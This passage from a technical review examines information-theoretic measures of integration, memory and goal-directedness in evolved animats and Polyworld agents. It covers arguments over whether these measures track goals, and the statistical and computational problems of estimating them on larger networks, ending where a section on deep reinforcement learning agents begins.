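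The passive runs also contrast with the control experiments of Joshi and colleagues, in which Φ_MC collapsed soon after random selection began. The measures differ, but the genomes probably explain part of the contrast. Most of a random Markov brain genome codes for nothing, so random mutations tend to break up the network. In Polyworld, random mutations bring the genome towards an even mix of ones and zeros, which codes for a larger network than the first agents had. Drift can therefore lower a measure in one system and raise it in another, so each system needs its own comparison with random survival.

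### Rewarding complexity alone

Yaeger also replaced natural selection with selection for C. The program kept a list of the 30 agents with the highest C so far and bred new agents from them. C rose to about 0.9, roughly three times the level in the other runs. After about 6,000 steps, most agents were spinning in tight circles and ignoring food and one another. Their behaviour later became more varied, but they still did not look for food.

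Spinning probably raises C throughout the network because it gives an agent a constantly changing view in which neighbouring pixels still resemble each other. Yaeger describes a single run in detail, but Yaeger and colleagues report that selecting purely for complexity consistently led to spinning. The result also casts some doubt on the comparison between driven and passive runs. Yaeger and colleagues assumed that differences in what the agents saw and did would have little effect on C. If spinning can raise C so much, some of the difference in C between the runs might come from behaviour rather than the structure of the brains.

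Selecting for complexity can also produce useful behaviour. Yaeger contrasts the spinning agents with a simulated robot arm that Sporns and Max Lungarella studied in 2006. Arms evolved for maximum complexity grasped a moving block as efficiently as arms evolved to grasp it. The block was the only non-random thing in the arm's surroundings, so the arm could get structured input only by attending to it. In Polyworld, an agent can get structured input from food, barriers and other agents, or simply by turning around.

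A measure is less useful as a target when agents can raise it more easily in other ways than by doing the task. The formula that Schossau, Adami and Hintze used limits this problem, because an animat can at most double its score by raising the measure, while solving all 80 trials instead of 40 multiplies the score by about 45.

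## Goal-directedness or adaptive complexity

In Polyworld, spinning agents that ignored food were about three times as complex as agents that looked for it. Complexity can therefore grow without the pursuit of any useful outcome. Most researchers who computed information measures on animats wanted to study complexity, representation or autonomy. It is a separate question whether the same measures could also quantify goal-directedness, the degree to which the pursuit of some outcome explains an agent's behaviour.

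### Four tests

A measure of goal-directedness should pass at least these tests:

1. Competence: among agents with the same goal, the value rises as they get better at reaching it.
2. Outcome: the calculation refers to something that the agent might be trying to bring about.
3. Change: when an experimenter alters the goal or the environment, the value shows whether the agent still pursues the outcome. An agent that finds a new route to it should keep a high value, and an agent whose old movements no longer lead there should not.
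4. Difficulty: agents that pursue their goals equally well get similar values, even if some of them have harder tasks.

The table applies the tests to the animat measures, using the results of the experiments described so far.

| Measure | Competence | Outcome | Change | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor-to-motor predictive information | Mixed: correlation with fitness of 0.63 in the maze, but falls as animats come to rely on memory | None | Follows the environment, not the goal | Tends to be lower in tasks that need memory |
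| Φ | Mixed: 0.94 and 0.79 for Φ_MC in the maze, 0.11 to 0.50 for Φ^Max in the block game | None | Φ^Max depends mainly on the wiring | Φ^Max is higher in tasks that need more memory |
| R | Mixed: 0.55 for Markov brains, no significant correlation for neural networks | Features of the world, but no outcome | Follows the environment, not the goal | Falls to zero if the sensors show what the agent had to remember |
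| A_m | Unknown: Albantakis compared only agents that completed every path | None | Follows the environment, not the goal | A_4 is about 0 bits with fixed cues and 1 bit with changing ones |

A thought experiment explains most of the entries for change. Suppose an animat plays Task 1 perfectly, catching blocks of size 1 and avoiding blocks of size 3. The experimenter then reverses the scoring without letting the animat evolve further. Its fitness falls from 100% to zero, but its movements and internal states stay the same, so all four measures keep the same values. A new environment does change the recordings, and therefore the measures, but the formulas do not take into account whether the animat still catches the right blocks.

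The results on difficulty are the strongest evidence against using Φ^Max to measure goal-directedness. Animats that evolved with one sensor switched off played worse than animats with two, but had higher Φ^Max. If Φ^Max measured how strongly an animat pursues its goal, these results would mean that losing a sensor made the animats pursue their goal more strongly.

### Two animats with the same score

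Albantakis addresses goals directly in *A Tale of Two Animats*. She compares two Markov brains that evolved in Task 1 and play perfectly. In one, signals run only forwards from the sensors to the motors, so its Φ^Max is zero. In the other, two internal nodes also feed back to each other. She describes the two brains as very similar in function, but equal scores do not guarantee identical movements.

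An observer can sum up either animat in the same way: it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. This description fits every trial, and it is also the rule that the experimenter used for selection. Albantakis asks whether it corresponds to anything in the animat itself. Her argument has three steps:

1. If a goal matters to a system, it must be present as information inside the system. Something for which the system has no mechanism makes no difference to it.
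2. Information inside a system consists of the limits that its nodes place on one another's past and future states. It does not come with labels. A neuron that fires whenever a person sees a picture of the actress Jennifer Aniston receives only electrical signals from other neurons, and none of those signals means "Jennifer Aniston".
3. The information must belong to something. In the feed-forward brain, any border around a group of nodes is arbitrary. In the other brain, the two internal nodes constrain each other and so set their own border.

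Albantakis concludes that only the integrated brain meets a necessary condition for having goals, but she does not claim that it has any. Its two internal nodes can form at most three concepts, which could at best amount to something like "this way, not that way" and "same" or "different". She thinks real goals would require an enormous number of mechanisms, and nobody yet knows how they would have to be arranged.

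On this view, Φ^Max indicates only whether a system is a candidate for having goals, not how goal-directed it is. The poor results in the table then matter less, because a measure of a necessary condition need not rise with competence. But the view gives no way to tell which candidates have goals, or how strongly they pursue them. The third step also relies on integrated information theory's account of what makes something a single entity, which many researchers reject.

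### Goals as a matter of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the opposing position, that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea. By this standard, two animats that behave identically are equally goal-directed, even if their nodes are connected differently.

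Albantakis agrees that describing behaviour in terms of goals is useful. For example, someone who sees an antelope running away can infer that there may be a lion. But she thinks this usefulness explains only why people see goals in animats, not whether the animats have them. The disagreement depends on whether having a goal is anything more than behaving as the goal predicts. Once an agent's behaviour is fully known, its wiring adds nothing to a prediction of what it will do next, but behaviour alone cannot show whether a goal matters to the agent itself.

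Another approach, teleosemantics, bases meaning on evolutionary history. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, give the standard example of a frog that snaps at small black spots. The spots carry meaning for the frog because they were associated with flies in its evolutionary past, and catching flies helped its ancestors survive. By this standard, the internal states of both animats could be about blocks, because selection preserved the circuits that responded to blocks in useful ways. An identical circuit assembled by chance would have no such meaning. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject the approach for their own purposes because it applies only to things with a history of natural selection.

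### Lattices with a high Φ and no purpose

Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2014 essay *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* argued that very simple systems can have an enormous Φ. A system of two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, each from 0 to 4, shows how. At every step, (*a*, *b*) becomes (*a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*), modulo 5. If both numbers start at random, neither new value alone gives any information about that number's old value, because the other number could have been anything. Together, however, the new values determine both old ones. Cutting the system in two therefore loses log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, for each number. On the older definition, Φ is 4.6 bits, all the information the two numbers can hold.

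Aaronson extends this to *n* numbers. Each new value is a weighted sum of all the old ones, with weights that make every part of the output depend on every part of the input as much as possible. After he adjusts the system to avoid ties between partitions, its Φ equals half of its information content. With enough numbers, Φ would exceed any plausible value for a human brain. Yet the system only evaluates a polynomial at a series of points, as the error-correcting codes on CDs and DVDs do.

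Tononi, whose theory Aaronson had criticized, accepted the implication and went further. Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi said even a large square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. The Φ of such a grid grows with the square root of the number of gates, while that of a single line of gates stays small at any length. Tononi argued that common sense is a poor judge of theories, since people once thought it obvious that the Sun went around the Earth. Aaronson answered that some clear cases fix what a word means. If a new kind of thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, people would conclude that it did not measure temperature.

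This reply is even stronger when applied to goals. Researchers disagree about which systems are conscious, but a grid that only combines bits is about as clear a case as one could find of a system without a purpose. Φ therefore cannot measure how purposeful a system is. The grid is not a counterexample to Albantakis's view, however, because she holds only that integration is necessary for goals. Aaronson himself allows that a large Φ might be a necessary condition for consciousness.

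### Unfolding a recurrent network

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, challenge the idea that integration is necessary. Their target is any theory that identifies consciousness with a particular causal structure, and they start from four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which for consciousness depend on what people report.
2. For every network with feedback, there is a feed-forward network that produces the same outputs from the same inputs, and vice versa.
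3. No experiment can distinguish two such networks without looking inside them.
4. Researchers cannot assume from the start that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

Doerig and colleagues conclude that a theory that ties consciousness to causal structure, such as integrated information theory, is false if it allows a feed-forward network to be conscious, and untestable if it does not. For example, suppose surgeons replaced the part of a person's brain that processes sound with a feed-forward implant that produced the same outputs from the same inputs. The person would describe the sound of rain exactly as before. Doerig and colleagues also show how to build a network for any given function with a Φ of zero or with an arbitrarily high one.

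The argument also applies if one replaces "is conscious" with "has a goal". If having goals requires feedback, then two agents could behave identically in every situation though only one has goals, and no behavioural test could reveal which. Albantakis accepts the mathematical premise, granting that a feed-forward controller with enough nodes and time could solve any task.

Critics of the argument mainly dispute the fourth premise, holding that measurements inside the brain can help test a theory. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, call for a science of causal structure that goes beyond functionalism and behaviourism. Looking inside is easy with animats because the experimenter knows every gate, but it shows only that a controller has feedback, which both sides already accept. They disagree about whether feedback has anything to do with having a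 goal, and the wiring diagram cannot show whether it does.

Doerig and colleagues concede that feed-forward networks usually need many more neurons than recurrent networks to do the same job, and that a brain has to fit inside a skull and limit its energy use. They therefore expect high Φ to accompany efficient information processing in real brains, even though it does not explain consciousness.

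### Information that a system needs to survive

Neither Φ nor A_m has a term for an outcome, and R refers to the world without distinguishing what the agent needs to know from what it merely happens to record. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define semantic information to make this distinction. For them, information is meaningful to a system if the system needs it to go on existing. They measure it as follows:

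1. Choose a system, its environment and a period of time. Choose a viability function, which expresses how well the system has maintained itself. Theirs is the negative entropy of the system's state, because a living thing can only be in a tiny fraction of the states that its matter could take.
2. Let the system run, and calculate its viability at the end.
3. Scramble some of the information that the system has about its environment at the start, and run it again.
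4. Find the scrambling that destroys the most information without changing the final viability. The information that is left is the semantic information.

A related quantity, the value of information, is the viability that a system loses when all the information is scrambled. Swapping rocks between fields hardly affects how many of them crumble within a year, so the information has almost no value for a rock. It also has almost no value for a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean for an hour. But a bird that has hidden food may starve if moved to a different forest.

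Kolchinsky and Wolpert model an agent that looks for food. The food is in one of five places in a row, each equally likely, and the agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is. It therefore has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information about the food's location. But it can eat from one place away, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle places. These cases have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and their entropy of 1.37 bits is the semantic information. The other 0.95 bits make no difference to the agent's survival. If the sensors showed nothing about the food, R would include all 2.32 bits.

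The value of information can also be negative. In a variant of the model, the agent moves away from the food, so it would survive better with less information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider such cases a form of misrepresentation.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also define a version of semantic information for what a system picks up while it runs, such as a bacterium's readings of which way food lies. It is the part of the information flow from the environment into the system (the quantity J from the measures of autonomy) that affects the system's survival. They suggest that the more semantic information a system has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent.

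This definition passes the outcome test, but its only outcome is survival, which does not suit most animats. An animat that misses every block still plays all 128 trials, so scrambling its memory would not shorten its existence, and its memory would carry no meaning under this definition. Polyworld's agents, which starve if they do not eat, are a better fit. One could replace survival with the number of trials that an animat solves, which would show how much of its R it uses. But the goal would then come from the experimenter, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid. They admit that the scientist also chooses the viability function, but they argue that one can define viability for any physical system and that an agent must usually survive to achieve anything else.

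Semantic information also depends on how demanding the environment is. If the food appeared only in the three middle places, the agent could always reach it and would need 0 bits, although it would be just as good at feeding itself.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. They represent the goal as a utility function *U*, which assigns a number to each possible result.

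To make predictions, they need a model of an agent that pursues *U* more or less well. For each level of success, they use the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing else about the agent. With a single choice to make, this behaviour has the form

p_β(a|s) = exp(β U(a,s)) / Σ exp(β U(a′,s))

where *s* is the situation, *a* is an action, and the sum runs over all available actions. The number β sets how strongly the model favours actions with high utility. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it comes to choose the best action every time. When an agent makes many choices in a row, the model also takes later utility into account.

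Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the advantage of the best-fitting model over random guessing:

MEG_U = max_β ⟨ Σ_t [ log₂ p_β(a_t|s_t) − log₂ (1/n) ] ⟩

Here *n* is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the agent's choices, and the angle brackets stand for the average over its actual behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms; using base 2 instead gives the result in bits.

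Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. The mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. If *U* is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best-fitting model has β = ln 2 and also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The average log-probability it gives the mouse's moves is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = −0.72, compared with −1 for random guessing. MEG is therefore 0.28 bits, or 0.19 nats, the unit they use. A mouse that always gets the cheese has the maximum MEG of 1 bit.

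For this mouse, MEG and sensor-to-motor information are both 0.28 bits, but they differ for other mice. Suppose there is also a lamp, which is on the left or right at random, independently of the cheese.

| Behaviour | Sensor-to-motor information | MEG for getting the cheese | MEG for ending up on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0 bits |
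| Always goes away from the cheese | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always goes to the lamp | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Always goes left | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The sensor-to-motor information shows how much the mouse's movements depend on what it senses, while MEG shows which outcome those movements serve. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same MEG score as one that always finds it, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such an agent a negative score. Without this change, reversing the scoring in Task 1 would not affect MEG, just as it does not affect the animat measures.

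Multiplying all the utilities by a nonzero constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change MEG. MEG is zero for any outcome that the agent cannot affect, so the purposeless grid would have zero MEG with respect to anything outside it that it does not influence.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. As the agent took more random actions, MEG fell towards zero. When they widened the goal from one square to as many as four, MEG for that goal fell even though the agents still acted optimally, because reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit.

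MEG therefore also has trouble with the difficulty test. The method for finding the best β uses only the agent's average utility, so for a given task and utility function, MEG depends on nothing else about the agent. If the utility is an animat's task score, MEG is fitness on a different scale. In the falling-block game, where each move has a fixed effect, every perfect animat would get the same value, whether or not it has a main complex. That value is log₂ of the ratio of possible move sequences to successful ones, which is 3 bits if one sequence in eight succeeds and 1 bit if half do.

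MEG is more informative when the goal is unknown. Researchers can then calculate it for a whole class of utility functions and take the highest value. In CliffWorld, this value stayed high as the official goal expanded to more squares, because the agents kept heading for the nearest goal squares and so seemed to pursue those in particular. But the result depends on which outcomes they include. Any agent that acts predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly the actions it performs. An agent can also seem to pursue a means as much as an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent that can affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome.

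They also point out that two almost identical agents can have very different scores if an early difference leads them into different parts of the environment. They suggest that tests in changed environments could separate an agent's true goals from others that merely fit its behaviour in one setting. MEG is calculated in a single environment and does not pass the change test.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise both behavioural measures such as MEG and attempts to find goals in a system's internal states. Both assume that someone can list the possible goals and specify them precisely enough to test for each one. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. The calculations partly support this, because a person has to supply the utility function for MEG, the viability function for semantic information and the features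 for R. But a result that depends on a stated hypothesis can still be correct or incorrect. For example, the hypothesis that the mouse wants the cheese predicts the movements of the mouse that always goes to the cheese, but predicts nothing about the mouse that follows the lamp.

### Memory and integration under tight limits

The animat measures are most useful as evidence of what a task requires from a small controller. Albantakis and colleagues made their prediction about Φ^Max conditional on the animats having only four internal nodes. The unfolding argument shows that this limit matters, because a feed-forward controller that stored every reading from two sensors over a 36-step trial would need about 70 nodes for storage alone. With only four, an animat has to reuse its nodes, and feedback is an efficient way to do so. Albantakis and colleagues add that evolution, unlike an engineer,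 has no reason to prefer a design whose parts have separate functions and are easy to understand, and that it favours whatever saves nodes and connections. Φ^Max was higher in animats that had harder memory tasks or lacked a sensor, which fits this explanation.

The animat measures are sensitive to task difficulty, which makes them unsuitable as scales of goal-directedness but useful for comparing what environments demand. A researcher can evolve animats with the same body and number of nodes in two environments, compare them at equal fitness, and infer which environment demands more memory or integration. This requires many lineages, because an animat can play perfectly with a Φ^Max of zero even where integration is common. Comparisons of the observed A_4 require fewer lineages, because it hardly differed between successful agents in the same condition of the path-following task.

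## Computing the measures on larger networks

Most evolved controllers had 16 on-off nodes or fewer, and Albantakis and colleagues computed Φ^Max for controllers of eight nodes. Even a small modern neural network has hundreds of nodes with continuous values. As networks grow, it becomes harder to search for the weakest link, to collect enough observations to estimate probabilities, and to turn continuous activity into discrete states. These difficulties do not affect all measures equally. For example, computing R requires good probability estimates but no search.

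### Searching through partitions

Finding Φ requires comparing all the ways of dividing a network into parts. A network of three nodes has five partitions: the undivided network, three that separate one node from the other two, and one that separates all three. For *n* nodes, the number of partitions is the *n*th Bell number, which grows faster than exponentially.

| Nodes | All partitions | Into two parts | Into equal halves |
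|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 877 | 63 | none |
| 10 | 115,975 | 511 | 126 |
| 12 | 4,213,597 | 2,047 | 462 |
| 18 | about 682 billion | 131,071 | 24,310 |
| 302 | more than 10^457 | about 4 × 10^90 | about 2 × 10^89 |

The last row is the size of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which Edlund and colleagues use as an example of a network too large to search completely. They calculated Φ for networks of up to 18 nodes with an exact algorithm that does not store the partitions. Finding the main complex takes longer than calculating Φ for the whole network, because the search covers every subset of the nodes. The subsets of *n* nodes have B(*n*+1) partitions in total, where B is the Bell number, so a 12-node network requires checking about 27.6 million partitions.

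Researchers can save time by considering only divisions into two parts, or only divisions into equal halves. The number of ways to divide a network into equal halves grows exponentially with *n*, as the table shows, not with the square of *n*, as *Measuring Integrated Information* (Mediano, Seth and Barrett, 2018) states. Considering only equal halves can also miss the weakest link, because an evolved controller often has a single idle node cut off from the rest.

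Toker and Sommer use clustering algorithms to find a few partitions that are probably close to the weakest link, then take the lowest value among them, as Mediano and colleagues describe. This works for networks of hundreds of nodes, but it may miss the true minimum and overstate Φ. Hidaka and Oizumi found an efficient exact search, but it applies only to dependence between nodes at a single moment.

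The simplest substitute is Φ_atom, which needs no search. But it is only an upper bound on Φ and can be large even when Φ is zero, as in the network of two separate couples.

### The cost of Φ^Max

*PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) presents the standard software for calculating Φ^Max. The software's running time grows in proportion to *n* × 53^*n*, because the numbers of states, subsets, mechanisms and cuts all grow exponentially. Mayner and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10 to 12 nodes.

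The test case is a ring of nodes, each connected to its neighbours in both directions. On 32 processor cores, the calculation took about 1 second for three nodes, 16 seconds for five and 2.75 hours for seven. Between five and seven nodes, each extra node multiplied the time by about 25. At that rate, a ring of ten would take nearly five years. The calculation can be much faster for sparser networks.

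Skipping every set of nodes that is not strongly connected saves the most computation. In such a set, some node cannot reach another by following the connections, so Φ^Max is always zero, as in a feed-forward network. Finding the largest strongly connected group is quick even in huge networks, and the main complex cannot be larger than this group. But finding the group does not give the value of Φ^Max, which can be zero even in a strongly connected network if some of the connections never make a difference. In a densely wired recurrent neural network, the group usually includes every hidden node, so there is nothing to skip.

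PyPhi also offers two approximations. "Cut one" tests only the cuts that separate a single node from the rest, so a seven-node network needs 14 one-way cuts instead of 126. It gives an upper bound on Φ and reduced the time for the ring of seven to about 38 minutes. "No new concepts" assumes that cutting a network never creates concepts absent from the intact network.

Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019), in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*, tested both approximations on 2,032 random networks of three to six nodes, which are small enough for an exact calculation. Both had correlations above 0.996 with the exact values. Assuming that the main complex is the whole network gave estimates that explained about 95% of the variation in the networks' highest Φ^Max. The assumption would fail for an animat, because its sensors can never be part of the main complex.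 A variant that first removes nodes without inputs or outputs avoids this problem and was slightly more accurate.

These shortcuts speed up the calculation, but the amount of computation still grows exponentially with network size, so Nilsen and colleagues conclude that the shortcuts only slightly increase the size of network that researchers can analyse. They all also require the network's transition probability matrix. To build this matrix by intervention for a network of 30 on-off nodes, an experimenter has to set the network into more than a billion states.

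### Too few observations

The measures that use recorded behaviour can be computed without the matrix, but they need probability estimates. Recordings of deterministic animats in the falling-block game are complete, but recordings from a larger or more random world are only a sample.

Suppose a network has ten on-off nodes, each set by a fair coin flip at every step. The network's present state gives no information about its next state, so its whole-system predictive information is zero. It has 1,024 possible states and therefore 1,048,576 possible transitions. A record of 1,000 transitions will contain almost no repeats. The joint entropy estimated from this record cannot exceed log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, which is the entropy of 1,000 different outcomes with equal frequencies. The true value is 20 bits.

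Counting therefore underestimates entropy, and the error is largest for the joint entropy because the pair (X, Y) has the most possible states. Mutual information subtracts the joint entropy, so its estimate comes out too high. The table shows the average estimate for the coin-flipping network. The last column gives a standard correction, (K_X − 1)(K_Y − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits, where K_X and K_Y are the numbers of possible states of X and Y, and N is the number of observations.

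| Recorded transitions | Estimated predictive information (true value 0) | Correction to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3 bits | 755 bits |
| 10,000 | 6.6 bits | 75 bits |
| 100,000 | 3.5 bits | 7.5 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.86 bits | 0.75 bits |
| 10,000,000 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits |

The correction works well once observations clearly outnumber possible transitions. With fewer observations, it is useless.

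Undersampling also creates false integration. For the same network and 1,000 transitions, the estimate of Φ_atom is about 9.2 bits, although the nodes are independent. This happens because the estimated uncertainty about the whole network's past is far too low, while the estimates for single nodes are nearly correct.

Undersampling also biases R upward. If a large network never enters the same internal state twice, each recorded state occurs with only one state of the environment, so knowing the internal state seems to remove all uncertainty. R then reaches its maximum, H(E|S), even if the network has stored nothing. A_m with a long history instead falls towards zero. One way to detect the error in R is to shuffle the internal states among the moments that share a sensor state and calculate R again. Any R that remains after shuffling comes from undersampling.

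Another common remedy is to add a pseudo-count, such as 1, to the count of every possible combination, including those that never occurred. This spreads out the estimated probabilities and pulls the mutual information estimate towards zero. In the example, it would add over a million pseudo-counts to 1,000 real observations. The estimate would then be almost zero even for a network that copied its state perfectly, where the true value is 10 bits. Kirkpatrick uses "pseudo-counts" differently, to mean the ordinary counts of states that an agent visits in its lifetime.

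In the maze experiment, Edlund and colleagues recorded about 100,000 steps for each animat. An animat's 12 nodes allow 16.8 million transitions, and the error in total information depends on how many of these occur. The error would be less than 0.01 bits for an animat that makes 1,000 different transitions, and could be about 0.1 bits for one that makes 20,000.

### A limit on guaranteed estimates

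Some methods avoid counting by calculating a lower bound on mutual information from samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no such method can guarantee a large value. Suppose that a method produces a lower bound that is correct with a probability of at least 99%, whatever the distribution of the data. Given N observations (at least 50), it will then almost always produce a bound of no more than

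2 ln N + 5

in nats, each of which is about 1.44 bits. A million observations can guarantee at most 47 bits, and a guarantee of 100 bits would take about 10^14 observations.

The proof relies on events too rare to appear in the sample more than once. If many states each occurred once, the data could come from a distribution with an enormous number of rare states or from one with far fewer. These distributions have very different entropies, but the observations look the same, so a method that must be correct in both cases has to report the smaller entropy.

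The limit applies only to methods that assume nothing about the data, and it matters only when the true value is large. R for a block's size, direction and location is at most 3 bits, so the theorem does not prevent us from measuring it, but the predictive information of a network with hundreds of nodes could be far above the limit.

McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee and estimating the two entropies in the formula separately. For R, this would mean training one model to predict the environment from the sensors and another to predict it from the sensors and internal states together. The difference between their average errors on new data, measured in bits, estimates R. The estimate is too high if the first model is poor and too low if the second is poor.

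### Cutting continuous activity into bins

Counting also requires discrete states, so researchers divide the continuous activity of a neural network into bins. Suppose a block moves left or right with equal probability, and a node's activity is 1 for right and −1 for left, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table assumes unlimited observations, so it shows only the effect of binning.

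| Bins | Entropy of the node | Information about direction |
|---|---|---|
| Above or below 0 | 1 bit | 0.37 bits |
| Width 1 | 2.6 bits | 0.46 bits |
| Width 0.1 | 5.9 bits | 0.49 bits |
| Width 0.01 | 9.2 bits | 0.49 bits |

The entropy of the node grows without limit, by about 1 bit each time the bin width halves, so it depends mostly on the choice of bins. The information about direction settles at 0.49 bits, because the growing term appears in both H(B) and H(B|E) and cancels out. The term also cancels out in R, where it appears in both H(B,S) and H(E,B,S), though wide bins still lower R somewhat. In this example, keeping one bit per node, as Marstaller and colleagues did with their neural networks, loses about a quarter of the information.

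Rounding the sensors can have the opposite effect. If a sensor's exact value shows the block's direction but its rounded value does not, a node that copies the sensor appears to hold information that the sensors lack. Its true R is zero, but the calculated value can be as high as 1 bit. The falling-block game avoids this problem because its sensors are either on or off.

The cancellation also depends on *E* having only a few possible values. If a node copies its own continuous activity without noise, its current state contains unlimited information about its next state, and each halving of the bin width adds another bit to the estimate. Whole-system predictive information, A* and A_m can all grow this way in a deterministic network with continuous values, so the results depend on the bins as much as on the network.

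Narrow bins also make undersampling worse. Ten nodes with eight bins each have more than a billion joint states, compared with 1,024 for ten on-off nodes.

### Estimators that do not count states

If the activity follows a Gaussian distribution, one can calculate entropy and mutual information from the variances and covariances of the nodes. There are 210 of these for 20 nodes, whereas the full distribution for 20 on-off nodes has more than a million probabilities. Barrett and Seth designed their measures of integrated information for recorded data of this kind, and Oizumi and colleagues use the same assumption to calculate Φ* for large systems.

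Like G-autonomy, the Gaussian formula captures only linear relationships, so it misses XOR. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) showed in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that it matched the true value for Gaussian data but failed when they replaced one variable with its cube, even though cubing is reversible and so does not change the mutual information.

Methods based on the distances between neighbouring data points handle nonlinear relationships, but according to Abdelaleem and colleagues, traditional methods often break down above about ten dimensions. Variational estimators instead train a neural network to distinguish real pairs of observations from random ones. The better the network does this, the higher the estimated mutual information. Estimates from InfoNCE, one of the most common variational estimators, cannot exceed the logarithm of the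 number of examples in a training batch, which is 7 bits for 128 examples. Another, SMILE, overestimated mutual information when the true value was large.

Abdelaleem and colleagues find that neural estimators can be reliable if the relationship between the variables depends on only a few underlying dimensions. On artificial data of this type, their method worked for variables with 500 dimensions and as few as 256 observations. The method checks for bias by repeating the estimate on smaller parts of the data. If the estimate changes systematically with the amount of data, it is biased. The method flags estimates that fail this check and also produces confidence intervals. The same check would be useful for animat measures.

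No estimator is best for all data. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) finds that methods based on neighbouring points are still best for small samples with few dimensions and little mutual information. Variational estimators need a number of observations that grows exponentially with the true mutual information. Many neural estimators do better if researchers compress the data first. For R, compressing the internal states is fairly safe, since it can only remove information about the environment. Methods that model the whole distribution do better when the data have many dimensions and the mutual information is large, but they need complex models even for simple relationships.

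### Six measures of integration on the same networks

Even with perfect estimates, one has to choose a measure. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) classified hundreds of possible versions of Φ and found that a few basic requirements reduce them to a handful. *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition* (2016) reported no known empirical tests of the quality of the measures designed for recorded data.

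Mediano and colleagues compared six measures on small simulated networks with Gaussian activity, for which they could calculate most quantities exactly. They cut every network into equal halves, so any differences between the measures come from the formulas and not from the search for a partition. They varied the strength of the connections and the correlation between the noise in different nodes. In their view, a good measure of integration should rise with connection strength and fall as the noise becomes more correlated.

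| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum Φ | Predictive information of the whole minus that of the parts | Erratic, and sometimes negative |
| Stochastic interaction | Added uncertainty about the past after the cut | Mostly reflects shared noise |
| Integrated synergy | Predictive information available only from the parts together | As expected |
| Φ* | Loss in decoding the past after the cut | As expected |
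| Geometric Φ | Distance from the closest model without the cut connections | Mostly reflects connection strength |
| Causal density | Average information transfer between pairs of nodes | As expected |

Edlund and colleagues used the stochastic interaction formula to compute Φ_MC in the maze. This measure is sensitive to shared noise, which supports the concern that agreement between the animats' sensors inflated the study's results.

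In a separate test, the researchers compared six networks of eight nodes with different wiring. The network in which every node was connected to every other scored lowest on all six measures. A one-way ring scored highest on four measures and second on the other two, behind a network that Barrett and Seth had optimised for high Φ. But the ranking depends on the overall strength of the connections. With weaker connections, the networks optimised for Φ had a higher whole-minus-sum Φ than the ring. An experimenter comparing two controllers could therefore get a different result by changing the measure or the connection strength.

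Mediano and colleagues did not include Φ^Max, which is harder to calculate. Nilsen and colleagues compared simpler measures with the highest Φ^Max that each of their random networks reached in any state. For many networks this value was exactly 0, because they were not integrated, or exactly 1, usually because they contained a simple loop. The table shows the rank correlations with and without the networks that had a value of 0 or 1.

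| Measure | All networks | Without values of 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states the network can reach | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Φ* | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The correlation between stochastic interaction and Φ^Max was below 0.54 even with all networks included. A result for Φ_MC is therefore weak evidence about Φ^Max, although Nilsen and colleagues calculated stochastic interaction for whole networks, without searching for a main complex.

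Low values of most of the simpler measures reliably indicated a low Φ^Max, but high values occurred with both high and low Φ^Max. Nilsen and colleagues consider the best of them useful for comparing groups of networks but unreliable for individual ones. None of them estimates Φ^Max for a particular state. The correlations may also be weaker in Markov brains. The random networks contained only nodes that compare the sum of their inputs with a threshold, and earlier work found weaker correlations for nodes that could compute any logical function.

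## Agents trained by deep reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards its environment supplies. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to increase the rewards. Many of these networks are recurrent, so they have memory and can be compared with animats.

### From animats to recurrent agents

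| Animat | Recurrent agent |
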